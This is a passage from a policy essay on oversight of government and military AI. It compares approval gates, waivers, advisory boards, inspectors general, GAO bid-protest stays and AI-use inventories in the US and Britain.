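The senior review of autonomous weapons has a similar problem. Its members must verify that any AI in a weapon is consistent with the department's strategy on responsible AI, but the division that helps staff understand that policy had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. GAO reported this in October, along with a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the ten officials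 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, though this may be partly excusable because some of the projects were at an early stage.

### High-impact AI in civilian agencies

Civilian agencies must stop using "high-impact" AI that does not meet the minimum practices in memo M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The rule also applies to systems already in use, and agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the system's operators, ensure they can intervene, consult users and the public, and give people affected by a decision a way to appeal.

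Each agency decides for itself whether it must stop using a model. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to pick out disability claims for rejection and has never assessed the model's impact. The agency's chief AI officer could order staff to stop using it. The officer could also waive the assessment, after finding in writing that doing one would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Or the officer could conclude that the model is not high-impact, because a human makes the final decision and the model's output is only one of several factors they consider. If the agency were using the model only in a small, time-limited trial, the trial could qualify for an exemption as a pilot.

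These choices belong to chief AI officers, whom agency heads appoint and whom the administration wants to promote AI within their agencies. An officer in that role will find it awkward to shut down a tool that has cleared a backlog of claims. But the officer probably understands the system better than anyone at OMB does. The memo also requires the officer to justify each waiver for a particular system in its particular setting, so a blanket waiver for a whole agency would not satisfy it.

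Agencies must report their waivers to OMB and publish a summary of each one, or state that they have none. No government-wide total appears to be public. A researcher would have to collect the statements from each agency's site, and if a page were missing, could not tell whether the agency had granted no waivers or had failed to report them. Even a complete count would leave out systems that agencies had decided were not high-impact, although public inventories of AI uses may reveal some of those.

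The memo does not apply to national security systems. An immigration agency running the phone-location project on an ordinary government system would probably have to meet the minimum practices, but an intelligence office running it on a classified network would not.

### The 2024 framework for national security AI

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for those systems. In October 2024 it published the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), with a companion framework that prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, or remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

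For other high-impact uses, the framework required minimum practices much like the civilian ones, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive them. The officer could not waive the prohibitions, which were therefore, on paper, the firmest limits on national security AI that the executive branch had set for itself. But they were narrower than they looked, because an office that mapped the friendships of millions of Americans to find foreign agents could say it was not tracking anyone "solely" for exercising a right.

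Trump's memorandum of June 2026 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework was the main guidance associated with NSM-25, so it is almost certainly no longer in force. Trump ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, consistent with the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". That policy was also due by 3 September, as was a classified annex. No replacement for the framework appears to be public.

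Trump's stated reason was that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as preserving clear lines of accountability, with commanders and agency heads responsible for how their people use AI. The memorandum also bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

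*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances on rights and privacy as lip service. That is too harsh on the censorship ban, which names a forbidden use, but fair on surveillance, where the memorandum forbids only what the law or the agency's own superiors already forbid. For example, the memorandum would allow an agency to analyse purchased location records wherever this was lawful and authorised.

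### The British double lock

In Britain, judges can block some surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to issue a warrant for intercepting communications or hacking into devices must normally first get the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. This requirement is known as the double lock. The prime minister appoints commissioners for three-year terms on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and senior judges. Removing one takes a vote of both houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment, so the prime minister cannot simply dismiss a commissioner who refuses a warrant.

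The Act also covers projects much like the American phone-location project. A British intelligence agency needs a double-locked warrant to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", a set of records mostly about people of no interest to the agency. This applies even if the agency bought the records from a broker. In 2024 Parliament created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, but a record of someone's movements over a year would be unlikely to qualify.

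A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who leads the other commissioners, and no minister can overrule the Commissioner's decision. In an urgent case the minister may issue the warrant alone, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the warrant lapses, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

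The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual reports typically record a handful of refusals a year against thousands of approvals, a rate well under 1%. Critics think the standard of review is too weak, because commissioners apply the principles a court uses when it reviews a government decision and do not decide the matter afresh. Defenders answer that those principles include asking whether an intrusion on privacy is proportionate, and that officials prepare more careful applications when they know a judge will read them, which could also explain the low refusal rate.

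The commissioners also depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 it emerged that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years kept intercepted material without the legally required safeguards. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held the material unlawfully and had failed to disclose the problem when it applied for warrants. The judges who approved some of those warrants had a veto that no minister could waive, and they might have used it if they had known about the problem.

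### Who can open each gate

| Gate | Trigger | What it can stop | Who can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review, Directive 3000.09 | A new or substantially changed autonomous weapon, unless exempt | Formal development, then fielding | The deputy secretary of defense, for urgent military need |
| Weapons legal review | Buying or modifying a weapon | A weapon the lawyers find unlawful | No waiver in Directive 3000.09, but a more senior lawyer may disagree |
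| Operational test report | A major programme ready for full production | Full production until Congress has the report | Nobody can waive the report, but a bad one does not block production |
| M-25-21 minimum practices | High-impact AI in a civilian agency | Any use that does not comply | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| 2024 national security framework | High-impact or prohibited AI uses | Prohibited uses and those that did not comply | The agency's chief AI officer, for the minimum practices; the President has since rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance |
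| British double lock | A surveillance warrant | The warrant | Only the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, on appeal; a minister can act first in an urgent case |

Three of the five American gates came with an express waiver, each held by an official of the same department or agency. The legal review has no such waiver, but the department's own lawyers conduct it. The test report is the only gate where a statute takes the decision away from the secretary, and the department just has to wait for a document. None of the five gives anyone outside the executive branch the power to refuse a deployment. How often officials use their waivers is unknown because the defence figures are not public and nobody seems to have added up the civilian ones.

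In his June memorandum, Trump also tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which their missions depend. The kind of blocking classifier OpenAI says it controls would be hard to reconcile with that instruction, unless the agency had agreed to it as part of the product.

The administration argues that every waiver should stay in the chain of command because voters can hold a president responsible for a war, but not a judge or a software company. This is a serious argument for decisions that cannot wait, but the British urgent procedure lets a minister act at once and still leaves the final decision to a judge. That procedure would work for the phone-location project, because a commissioner who refused approval on the third day could have the map destroyed, but not for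 an autonomous weapon, which may already have killed someone by then.

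## Bodies that can only advise or record

An American intelligence office can start a phone-location project without a judge's approval. Most of the people whose job is to question such a project can only give opinions, write reports or resign. Some have helped end large programmes, while others have met for years with little visible effect.

In *Offices of Goodness*, Schlanger (2014) uses the title phrase for offices that promote a value their political creators care about but that is not central to their agency's work. A privacy office in an intelligence agency is a typical example. Its staff advise the people who run operations but run none themselves. Margo Schlanger, a law professor, ran such an office, the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security, in 2010 and 2011.

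Schlanger argues that such an office needs influence and commitment, and that someone has to deliberately build and maintain them unless the office is only for show. Influence is the ability to change what the agency does, and commitment is the staff's continuing attachment to the value they are there to defend. The two can conflict, because colleagues stop inviting an adviser who objects to everything to meetings, and the adviser may stop objecting to keep being invited. Boards outside the agency and corporate ethics boards have the same problem.

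### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

In 2007 Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Members can read classified files and question officials. They can advise an agency against a plan but cannot block it. If the agency goes ahead anyway, the board must include the case in its regular reports to Congress, so the board, rather than the official, keeps the record of overrides.

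The board could examine an intelligence office that mapped Americans' contacts to look for terrorists, but it would have a weaker claim to examine an immigration agency that used the same records to find people to deport.

The best-known success of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concerned the NSA's phone records programme. For years the agency had collected records of who called whom, and when, covering millions of Americans. In January 2014 the board concluded by three votes to two that the programme had no sound legal basis and should end. Its members had reviewed the cases the government cited as successes and found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

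The board shares the credit with others. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had revealed the programme to newspapers in 2013, and an appeals court ruled it unlawful a few weeks before Congress acted. The law behind the programme was about to expire, so Congress had to vote on it. But the board checked the success stories against the secret files, which no journalist could have done.

The board was less successful with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and, in the process, also collects many Americans' messages. In September 2023, three of the five members recommended requiring court approval for searches of this material for particular Americans. The next spring, the House of Representatives split 212 to 212 on an amendment requiring warrants for such searches. The tie defeated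 the amendment, and Congress renewed the law without a warrant requirement.

On 27 January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). One Republican seat was already empty, which left a single member, Beth Williams. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. LeBlanc and a colleague sued. A district judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in May, but the appeals court in Washington suspended that ruling in July.

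The board had lost its quorum before. According to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), members hurried to finish several classified reports, including one on the CIA, before departures in 2017 left too few of them for a quorum. The board did not regain its quorum until October 2018.

This time the board's work has continued through staff reports. In April 2026, when Williams was still the only member, the board published a report supporting the Section 702 powers, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who calls the dismissals illegal, told people not to "fall for it". A spokesperson replied that the board was producing professional staff reports under rules its members adopted in October 2024, when they still had a quorum.

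Readers of the 2014 report could compare the majority's reasons with those of two dissenters who had seen the same files. A report from a one-member board has no dissent, so Congress cannot tell whether a full board would have agreed. The staff may still do careful work, and Williams was entitled to her view of Section 702.

The European Union also has a stake in the board, which helps check the safeguards that allow companies to move personal data from Europe to the United States. The PCLOB's *Events and Press* page records a discussion of that role with the EU's justice commissioner. European regulators therefore have some reason to press for a working board, though they are mainly concerned with Europeans' data.

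### Inspectors general

Inspectors general audit and investigate the federal departments they work in, and report to both Congress and the department's head. They can normally demand any record the department holds, but they can only recommend what it should do.

In September 2023 the inspector general for Homeland Security reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and two other agencies had used purchased phone-location data without the privacy assessments that federal law requires. The department's privacy office, an Office of Goodness in Schlanger's sense, had not enforced its own rules. The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment. ICE refused, saying the data helped its investigations. It reportedly stopped some months later, then bought another phone-tracking tool in 2025.

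An earlier report had much more effect. In March 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general revealed that the FBI had sent phone companies at least 739 "exigent letters", in which it demanded customers' records at once and promised legal papers that often never followed. The FBI banned the letters that month and later set up a compliance office. It could give up the letters because it had lawful ways to get the same records. ICE would have had to give up the data itself, at least for a while.

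The defence secretary can stop the Department of Defense's inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry that involves a listed sensitive subject, such as operational plans or intelligence. The secretary must first find that stopping it is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell the responsible committees in Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

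This override procedure is well drafted because it names the official, the recipients and the deadlines. But an inquiry into a classified targeting model would easily fall within the listed subjects, and the committees would learn only that the secretary had stopped it, not what the investigators might have found.

A President can also remove the investigator. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Department of Defense, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate the inspectors general, because he could have given the notice and dismissed them again.

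The office kept working under an acting head. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by using his own phone and the messaging app Signal to send details of planned strikes in Yemen. Hegseth, who had declined an interview, called the report an exoneration, and Trump kept him in office. The finding was public, but the only person who could punish the department's most senior official did not want to. The deterrence model predicts that a log will fail in this situation.

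### Panels that discuss policy

Unlike inspectors general, who at least investigate particular events, the British defence ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel mostly discusses general policy. The ministry set it up in 2021 to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge". The panel has no authority to make decisions and no formal place among the ministry's boards. Its members include academics, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems and the director of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons.

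The panel seems to have had most influence early on, when its advice underpinned the ethical principles for AI that the ministry published in 2022. The ministry had not yet committed itself to a text, so it could easily accept suggestions.

The panel is supposed to meet several times a year. It held its seventh meeting in January 2024 (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2024) and its eleventh in December 2025, which makes five meetings in 23 months. At the tenth, members heard three presentations on AI agents, systems that take actions with some independence. They discussed the risks but took no decision on any deployment (Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). An official said the next meeting would include an analysis of the ministry's assurance statements on responsible AI, which would have shown the panel something about how the ministry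 was applying the principles.

The next meeting came almost ten months later, and the Ministry of Defence minutes do not mention the analysis. The ministry had been reorganising and had still not confirmed who would chair the panel in future. Members asked to meet more often, and the secretariat promised a schedule. Members also said that operators need ways to disagree with a machine, and that doctrine might cover how to trace the many small decisions AI has shaped before anyone picks a target. The chair's closing list of actions included neither idea.

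A ministry can still learn from conversations like these, and publishing the minutes lets outsiders see what its advisers told it. But a panel that meets about every six months and sees no individual system cannot warn anyone about a particular deployment.

The US Department of Defense had a similar lapse with its Responsible AI Working Council, where its components share advice on using AI responsibly. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four components ran into problems that more collaboration could have eased. GAO found that the council still had no charter defining its role and how often it meets, and warned that it might lapse again.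 The department agreed to write a charter.

The working group that OpenAI announced with its contract amendments in March 2026 may turn out the same way. OpenAI said the department planned to bring together leaders of AI companies and cloud providers with its own policy and operational staff, and called the group "an important forum for ongoing dialogue". The announcement did not say the group could see how the department uses a model or have an objection recorded. No charter or list of members appears to be public.

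A forum like this could be useful. A company that discovers a new way to trick its model into ignoring instructions could warn the department and its competitors together. But the forum would be a weak check on the department, because the outside members all sell to the department or hope to. An executive who objected to the phone-location project would be criticising a customer in front of rivals who could take over the work. No member would represent the people whose phones are in the records.

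### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an outside ethics board in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. Axon gave up little, because the technology was not yet reliable enough and the company had no product ready to sell.

In the spring of 2022 the board considered a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted eight to four against. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Board members had begged the company to hold back. The plan went far beyond the trial they had rejected, because it involved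 stationing drones in schools and live access to school cameras.

Axon paused the project on 5 June. The next day, nine of the twelve members announced they were resigning. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had been willing to let police test the drone but resigned anyway. Smith regretted that they had withdrawn before the company could address their questions, and said he had meant to start a public discussion.

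The vote failed to restrain Smith. The effect of the resignations is harder to judge, because Axon announced its pause amid wider criticism, before they became public. Police departments and investors did learn from them that the company's own advisers no longer trusted it. But once members resign, the company no longer has to listen to them. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list, the kind of product the board had advised against in 2019.

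### Google's review of its own contracts

Google checks its military work internally, so there is no vote to report. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned in October 2026, told the BBC that the company's governance and oversight were neither meaningful nor sufficient for safe deployment of AI in military and classified settings. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports both statements and adds that a second researcher, Sofia Liguori, left the same month after being on leave since Google signed its agreement with the department.

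Kirsch had worked at the company but may not have seen the review of a classified contract, so his criticism does not prove that the reviewers did a poor job. Google's reply does not answer his criticism, because a company can compare every contract with its principles and still approve them all. Google did not say whether the reviewers had ever rejected or changed a contract.

Google also controls the standard its reviewers apply. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms. A reviewer who might have relied on that promise to stop a targeting contract would now need another reason. And reviewers assess a contract before Google signs it, but the terms Google accepted in April leave most of the important choices to the department afterwards.

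Google employees have changed a company decision without having a formal role in it. In 2018, after thousands of them protested against Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage, Google said it would not seek further work on the project. The contract was small, and Google had many engineers it wanted to keep. In 2026, more than 600 employees asked the company to refuse classified work, but it signed a deal for such work the same day.

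### How contract protests work

Like the privacy board, GAO cannot give orders, but agencies nearly always follow its recommendations on contract awards. Because GAO belongs to Congress, it cannot constitutionally command an executive agency. If it agrees with a losing bidder that the agency broke the rules, it can only recommend a remedy, such as evaluating the bids again.

Congress strengthened this advice in the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 by making the agency wait for it. If a company protests before the award, the agency generally may not award the contract until GAO decides. If the agency has already awarded the contract, it must tell the winner to stop work if GAO notifies it of the protest within ten days of the award or five days of a required debriefing. In a debriefing, officials explain to a loser why it lost. The stay is automatic, so the protester does not have to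 ask a judge for it. GAO must decide within 100 days.

The agency can override the stay if the head of its contracting organisation, who outranks the contracting officer, finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances will not allow the government to wait. After an award, the official may instead find that continuing the work is in the best interests of the United States. The agency must inform GAO of the finding.

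The protester can then challenge the override in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Reilly's Wholesale Produce v. United States* (2006), a judge set out four questions that the court has often used since. The first two are what harm waiting would cause and whether the agency could manage another way, such as by extending the previous supplier's contract. The others are whether the benefits of going ahead would outweigh the costs if the protest succeeded, and how the override would affect fair competition. Judges disagree about how strictly to apply these questions, but an agency that justifies an override only by saying the work is urgent may well lose.

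The Reagan administration at first told agencies to ignore the stay, arguing that an arm of Congress could not delay executive decisions. It gave way in 1985, after a court ruled against it and a House committee moved to cut off funding for the attorney general's office.

When GAO reports a refusal to Congress, it must also say whether Congress should act. It can suggest a law to compensate the company, the cancellation of funds or an investigation. The table combines figures from GAO (2025), the GAO report for 2024 and the National Law Review's *GAO's FY 2026 Bid Protest Report*.

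| Fiscal year | Protests decided on the merits | Upheld | Protests that won some relief | Refusals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 386 | 61 (16%) | 52% | 1 |
| 2025 | 380 | 53 (14%) | 52% | 1 |
| 2026 | 412 | 43 (10%) | 50% | 0 |

Over the three years, GAO upheld 157 protests and reported two refusals. The true refusal rate is very low but a little higher than two in 157, because GAO often counts several protests against one award separately. GAO's annual reports do not count overrides of the stay, so they cannot show how often agencies went ahead without waiting.

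GAO upheld a smaller share of protests in 2026 than in any other year in its reports going back to 2001, according to Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026). Protesters still got some relief about half the time, mostly because agencies chose to correct an award before GAO ruled. An agency with a weak case would rather correct the award than keep a project frozen for 100 days and probably lose. Agencies do not have to explain these corrections, and some may just be an easy way to end a protest, since a new evaluation can produce the same winner.

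The stay also gives companies a reason to protest just to cause delay. Congress included a "loser pays" provision in the defence authorisation act for 2026 to discourage frivolous protests. Three lawyers from Covington & Burling replied in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that there is no wave of frivolous protests in the GAO figures.

### The protest without a stay

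The refusal reported in 2025 shows how much GAO relies on the stay. ATP Gov bid about $300 million to supply the Air Force with portable satellite terminals, and iGov Technologies bid about $180 million. The Air Force chose iGov, although its terminal did not yet have the certification the Air Force had required. GAO upheld ATP's protest in December 2024.

ATP had protested too late to get the automatic stay, so iGov kept working on the order during the protest. The Air Force asked GAO for a milder remedy more than a month after the decision, past the deadline for such a request. It then refused to reopen the competition, saying that ending iGov's contract would cost too much and that the delay would harm national security. It added that a new evaluation would probably force it to buy ATP's terminal, which was less capable and more expensive.

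GAO replied that the Air Force had increased those costs by letting iGov carry on. ATP could have offered a better terminal if it had known that certification could come later. GAO asked Congress to pass a law making the Air Force pay ATP's bid preparation costs, but wrote that the company had been "left with no effective relief". The Air Force never disputed that it had broken the rules, but by then it had a working contract, much as an intelligence office would already have its map.

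### What separates the cases

Agencies carry out nearly all of GAO's protest recommendations, but within four years they carry out only about three quarters of its audit recommendations, so GAO's reputation cannot explain its success with protests. In the October 2026 audit that covered the Responsible AI Working Council, GAO asked Congress to order the department to carry out AI recommendations from earlier years. GAO's auditors are as independent as the lawyers who handle its protests, but an audit, unlike a protest, does not halt anything while the agency considers it.

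The stay is therefore probably the most important difference. In Schlanger's terms, it gives GAO influence that its staff do not have to win again at every meeting. An expiry date can have some of the same effect, as it did for the NSA's phone records programme in 2015, because officials lose the programme if nobody acts. But it is less reliable. When Section 702 was due to expire in 2024, Congress renewed it without the warrant requirement.

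A protest also begins with a losing bidder, which has a reason to complain. The bidder knows that it lost, can pay lawyers and may still win the contract. The privacy board and the inspectors general have to find problems themselves or wait for a tip, and officials choose what the British panel discusses.

Agencies also follow advice more readily when it leaves them another way to get what they want. The FBI could still get phone records after it gave up exigent letters, and an agency that repeats a competition still gets its equipment. ICE had no substitute for the location data it wanted, and Smith had none for the drone. The protest figures are therefore a poor guide to how the department would treat advice to abandon a targeting system.

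Finally, a review body must be able to give unwelcome advice without being closed or having its members dismissed. The President cannot dismiss the head of GAO, who serves a single 15-year term. The privacy board's members had six-year terms, but these did not protect them from dismissal. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to close the civil rights office that Schlanger had led, along with two ombudsman's offices, complaining that they obstructed immigration enforcement. The department later told a court that it would keep performing the duties the law required, with far fewer staff. Both the complaint and the attempt to close the civil rights office suggest that it still had some influence.

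Even GAO's procedure would do little about the phone-location project. Only companies with a stake in the contract may file a protest, so the people in the records could not file one even if they knew about the project. A rival data broker could protest that the agency had scored the bids unfairly, but not that the agency should not obtain records of Americans' movements. GAO also generally reviews awards under other transaction agreements only to decide whether the agency was entitled to use one. The department used this kind of agreement for its first deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

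## What transparency reports can enforce

People whose phones appear in a government database cannot object to a project they have never heard of. They could learn about it from a transparency report, as could a legislator or reporter who might take up their case. But publication alone doesn't stop a project, because an agency can describe it accurately on its website and continue.

### From a duty to a consequence

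A transparency report changes what officials do only if someone is required to write it and its contents are specific enough to check. Someone with a stake in the findings must then read it and be able to impose a consequence, such as cutting a budget, changing the law, suing, voting officials out or damaging their reputations.

The annual accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges have everything needed for enforcement: a filing date set by law, outside auditors who check the figures, shareholders who stand to lose money, and a regulator that can fine a company for filing late or lying.

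Reports on government AI are often too vague to check. For example, nobody can disprove an agency's statement that "all AI outputs receive appropriate human review". If the agency instead reports that two officers reviewed 9,000 outputs in March, readers can work out that each officer reviewed about 200 per working day, and a legislator can ask how careful those reviews were.

### The yearly lists of federal AI uses

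In December 2020 President Trump ordered civilian agencies to list their uses of AI, and in 2022 Congress required a yearly public inventory by law. Each entry covers one use and gives its purpose, its stage of development and whether the agency considers it high-impact. The minimum practices in memo M-25-21 apply to high-impact uses.

The lists have grown quickly. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports roughly 700 uses in the 2023 edition and 2,133 in the 2024 edition. OMB published the latest edition, covering 2025, in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec (2026).

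Growth in AI use itself is harder to measure. GovExec calculates a rise of 105% from a 2024 total of 1,757, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a rise of nearly 70% from 2,133. The lower 2024 total probably leaves out late entries. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase from the higher total. A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had begun to list research projects it used to leave out.

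GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared 20 agencies' early lists of AI uses with the government's instructions and found that only five agencies had given full information on every use. Others had left out required items, such as whether a system was already running, and two had listed software they later decided was not AI.

The form has improved since then, but it still requires little that an outsider could verify. For a deployed high-impact use, the agency must state whether it tested the system, whether anyone reviewed it independently and whether people can appeal. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes these multiple-choice questions, so an agency can report that it tested a system without publishing any error rates.

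A yearly list also goes out of date. The Justice Department listed 50 uses at the FBI in January 2026. In August, Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). A spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. Nothing in that reply is improper, but a tool could affect thousands of cases and become routine before the public learned of it.

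The Small Business Administration shows what happens when an agency does not publish. It had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but it did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. GAO criticised the agency in May and recommended that it write proper reporting procedures, and the agency agreed. A House bill, H.R. 8664, would order the agency to carry out the recommendation and send two committees a plan within 45 days, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general added criticisms in September, including of how it classified high-impact uses. More than three years after Congress created the duty to publish, the agency had faced only criticism,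 recommendations and a proposed second law for ignoring it.

### What agencies did when a deadline came

Most inventory entries have no consequences, but agencies had to stop using high-impact systems that missed the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. The inventories let outsiders see how agencies responded.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or dropped every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard questions for 90 deployed systems, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and withdrew four others from full use. These are real effects, though the evidence comes mostly from the agencies themselves.

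Other agencies changed the label from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for an AI system for managing records, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools. Some of these changes were probably justified, since an office assistant rarely decides anyone's rights. But across the government, the 2025 edition lists 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Many agencies explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

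Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, because the AI often informs a person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would cover many harmless tools, but an inspector could apply it by watching an official work for a morning.

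The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes two changes that gave readers less information than before. Customs and Border Protection lowered the rating of a traveller identity tool without giving a reason and erased its published answers about safeguards. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to the exempt "pilot" status, though the department had said it became operational in September 2025, and deleted its safeguard answers too.

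The same update showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. It also listed as retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. Public scrutiny or the deadline may have contributed to its retirement, but the inventory includes no reason.

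The FBI had not completed any of the required practices for its nine deployed high-impact systems when the Justice Department published its list in January. The department missed the April deadline and still had not posted an update by August. OMB can press a slow agency, but a member of the public probably could not sue to enforce OMB's instructions to other officials.

Waivers barely appear in the inventories. The Department of Energy reported one, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it had rated that tool as not high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver. Other agencies may have had no trouble meeting the rules. They may also have found it easier to change a tool's label, since a waiver requires a public justification and several labels were changed without one.

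### The exemptions for defence and intelligence

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory of their AI uses. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic or applied research. These exclusions can cover a large share of an agency's AI uses. In June 2025 the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses, 65 of which were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

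OMB lets an agency withhold a use if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, but not to hide inefficiency, error or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. An immigration agency that ran the phone-location project on an ordinary system would therefore need a good reason to leave it out, whereas an intelligence office would not.

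OMB's exemption from publishing waivers is narrower and covers only the intelligence agencies. The Department of Defense doesn't have to list its AI uses, but it must publish its waivers for systems that M-25-21 covers. Those might include a tool for screening job applicants but not a classified targeting model. An agency that withholds a use from the public must still publish how many withheld uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

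Classified programmes could follow the same rule. An enemy would learn very little from a count, but a committee that saw it rise from two to forty in a year would know what to ask about.

### Britain's register of algorithms

In 2021, the British government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for public bodies to record tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Each record explains what the tool does, what data it uses, who is responsible for it and how staff review its output. This information can help someone challenge a decision, but a record need not show how often staff disagree with the tool.

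For three years hardly anyone filed a transparency record. The register held six records at the end of 2022. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use the standard, but by November the register held only nine. The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had added a record since the announcement. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector had not taken openness seriously enough.

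Officials published 14 records the following month. The total reached 33 in January 2025 and has grown since. Departments must already have been preparing some of those records when the newspaper story appeared, but the timing suggests that they responded more to embarrassment than to the rule. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee still criticised the slow progress in March 2025.

Campaigners exposed the gaps in the government's register by making their own list. In 2023 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, published details of more than 40 automated tools, which it had found largely through freedom of information requests. For most of the next two years, its list was far longer than the government's. The British requirement has exemptions for national security, and because it is a policy rather than a statute, a department that ignores it faces no fine.

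### Reports that only Congress reads

Members of the congressional defence committees can see classified reports and can refuse to fund a weapon, so they are much better placed than the public to act on what they read. Congress has given them three kinds of report on autonomous weapons.

The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to tell the committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. If Hegseth has signed the revision that was due on 3 September, the committees should know, even though the public does not. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

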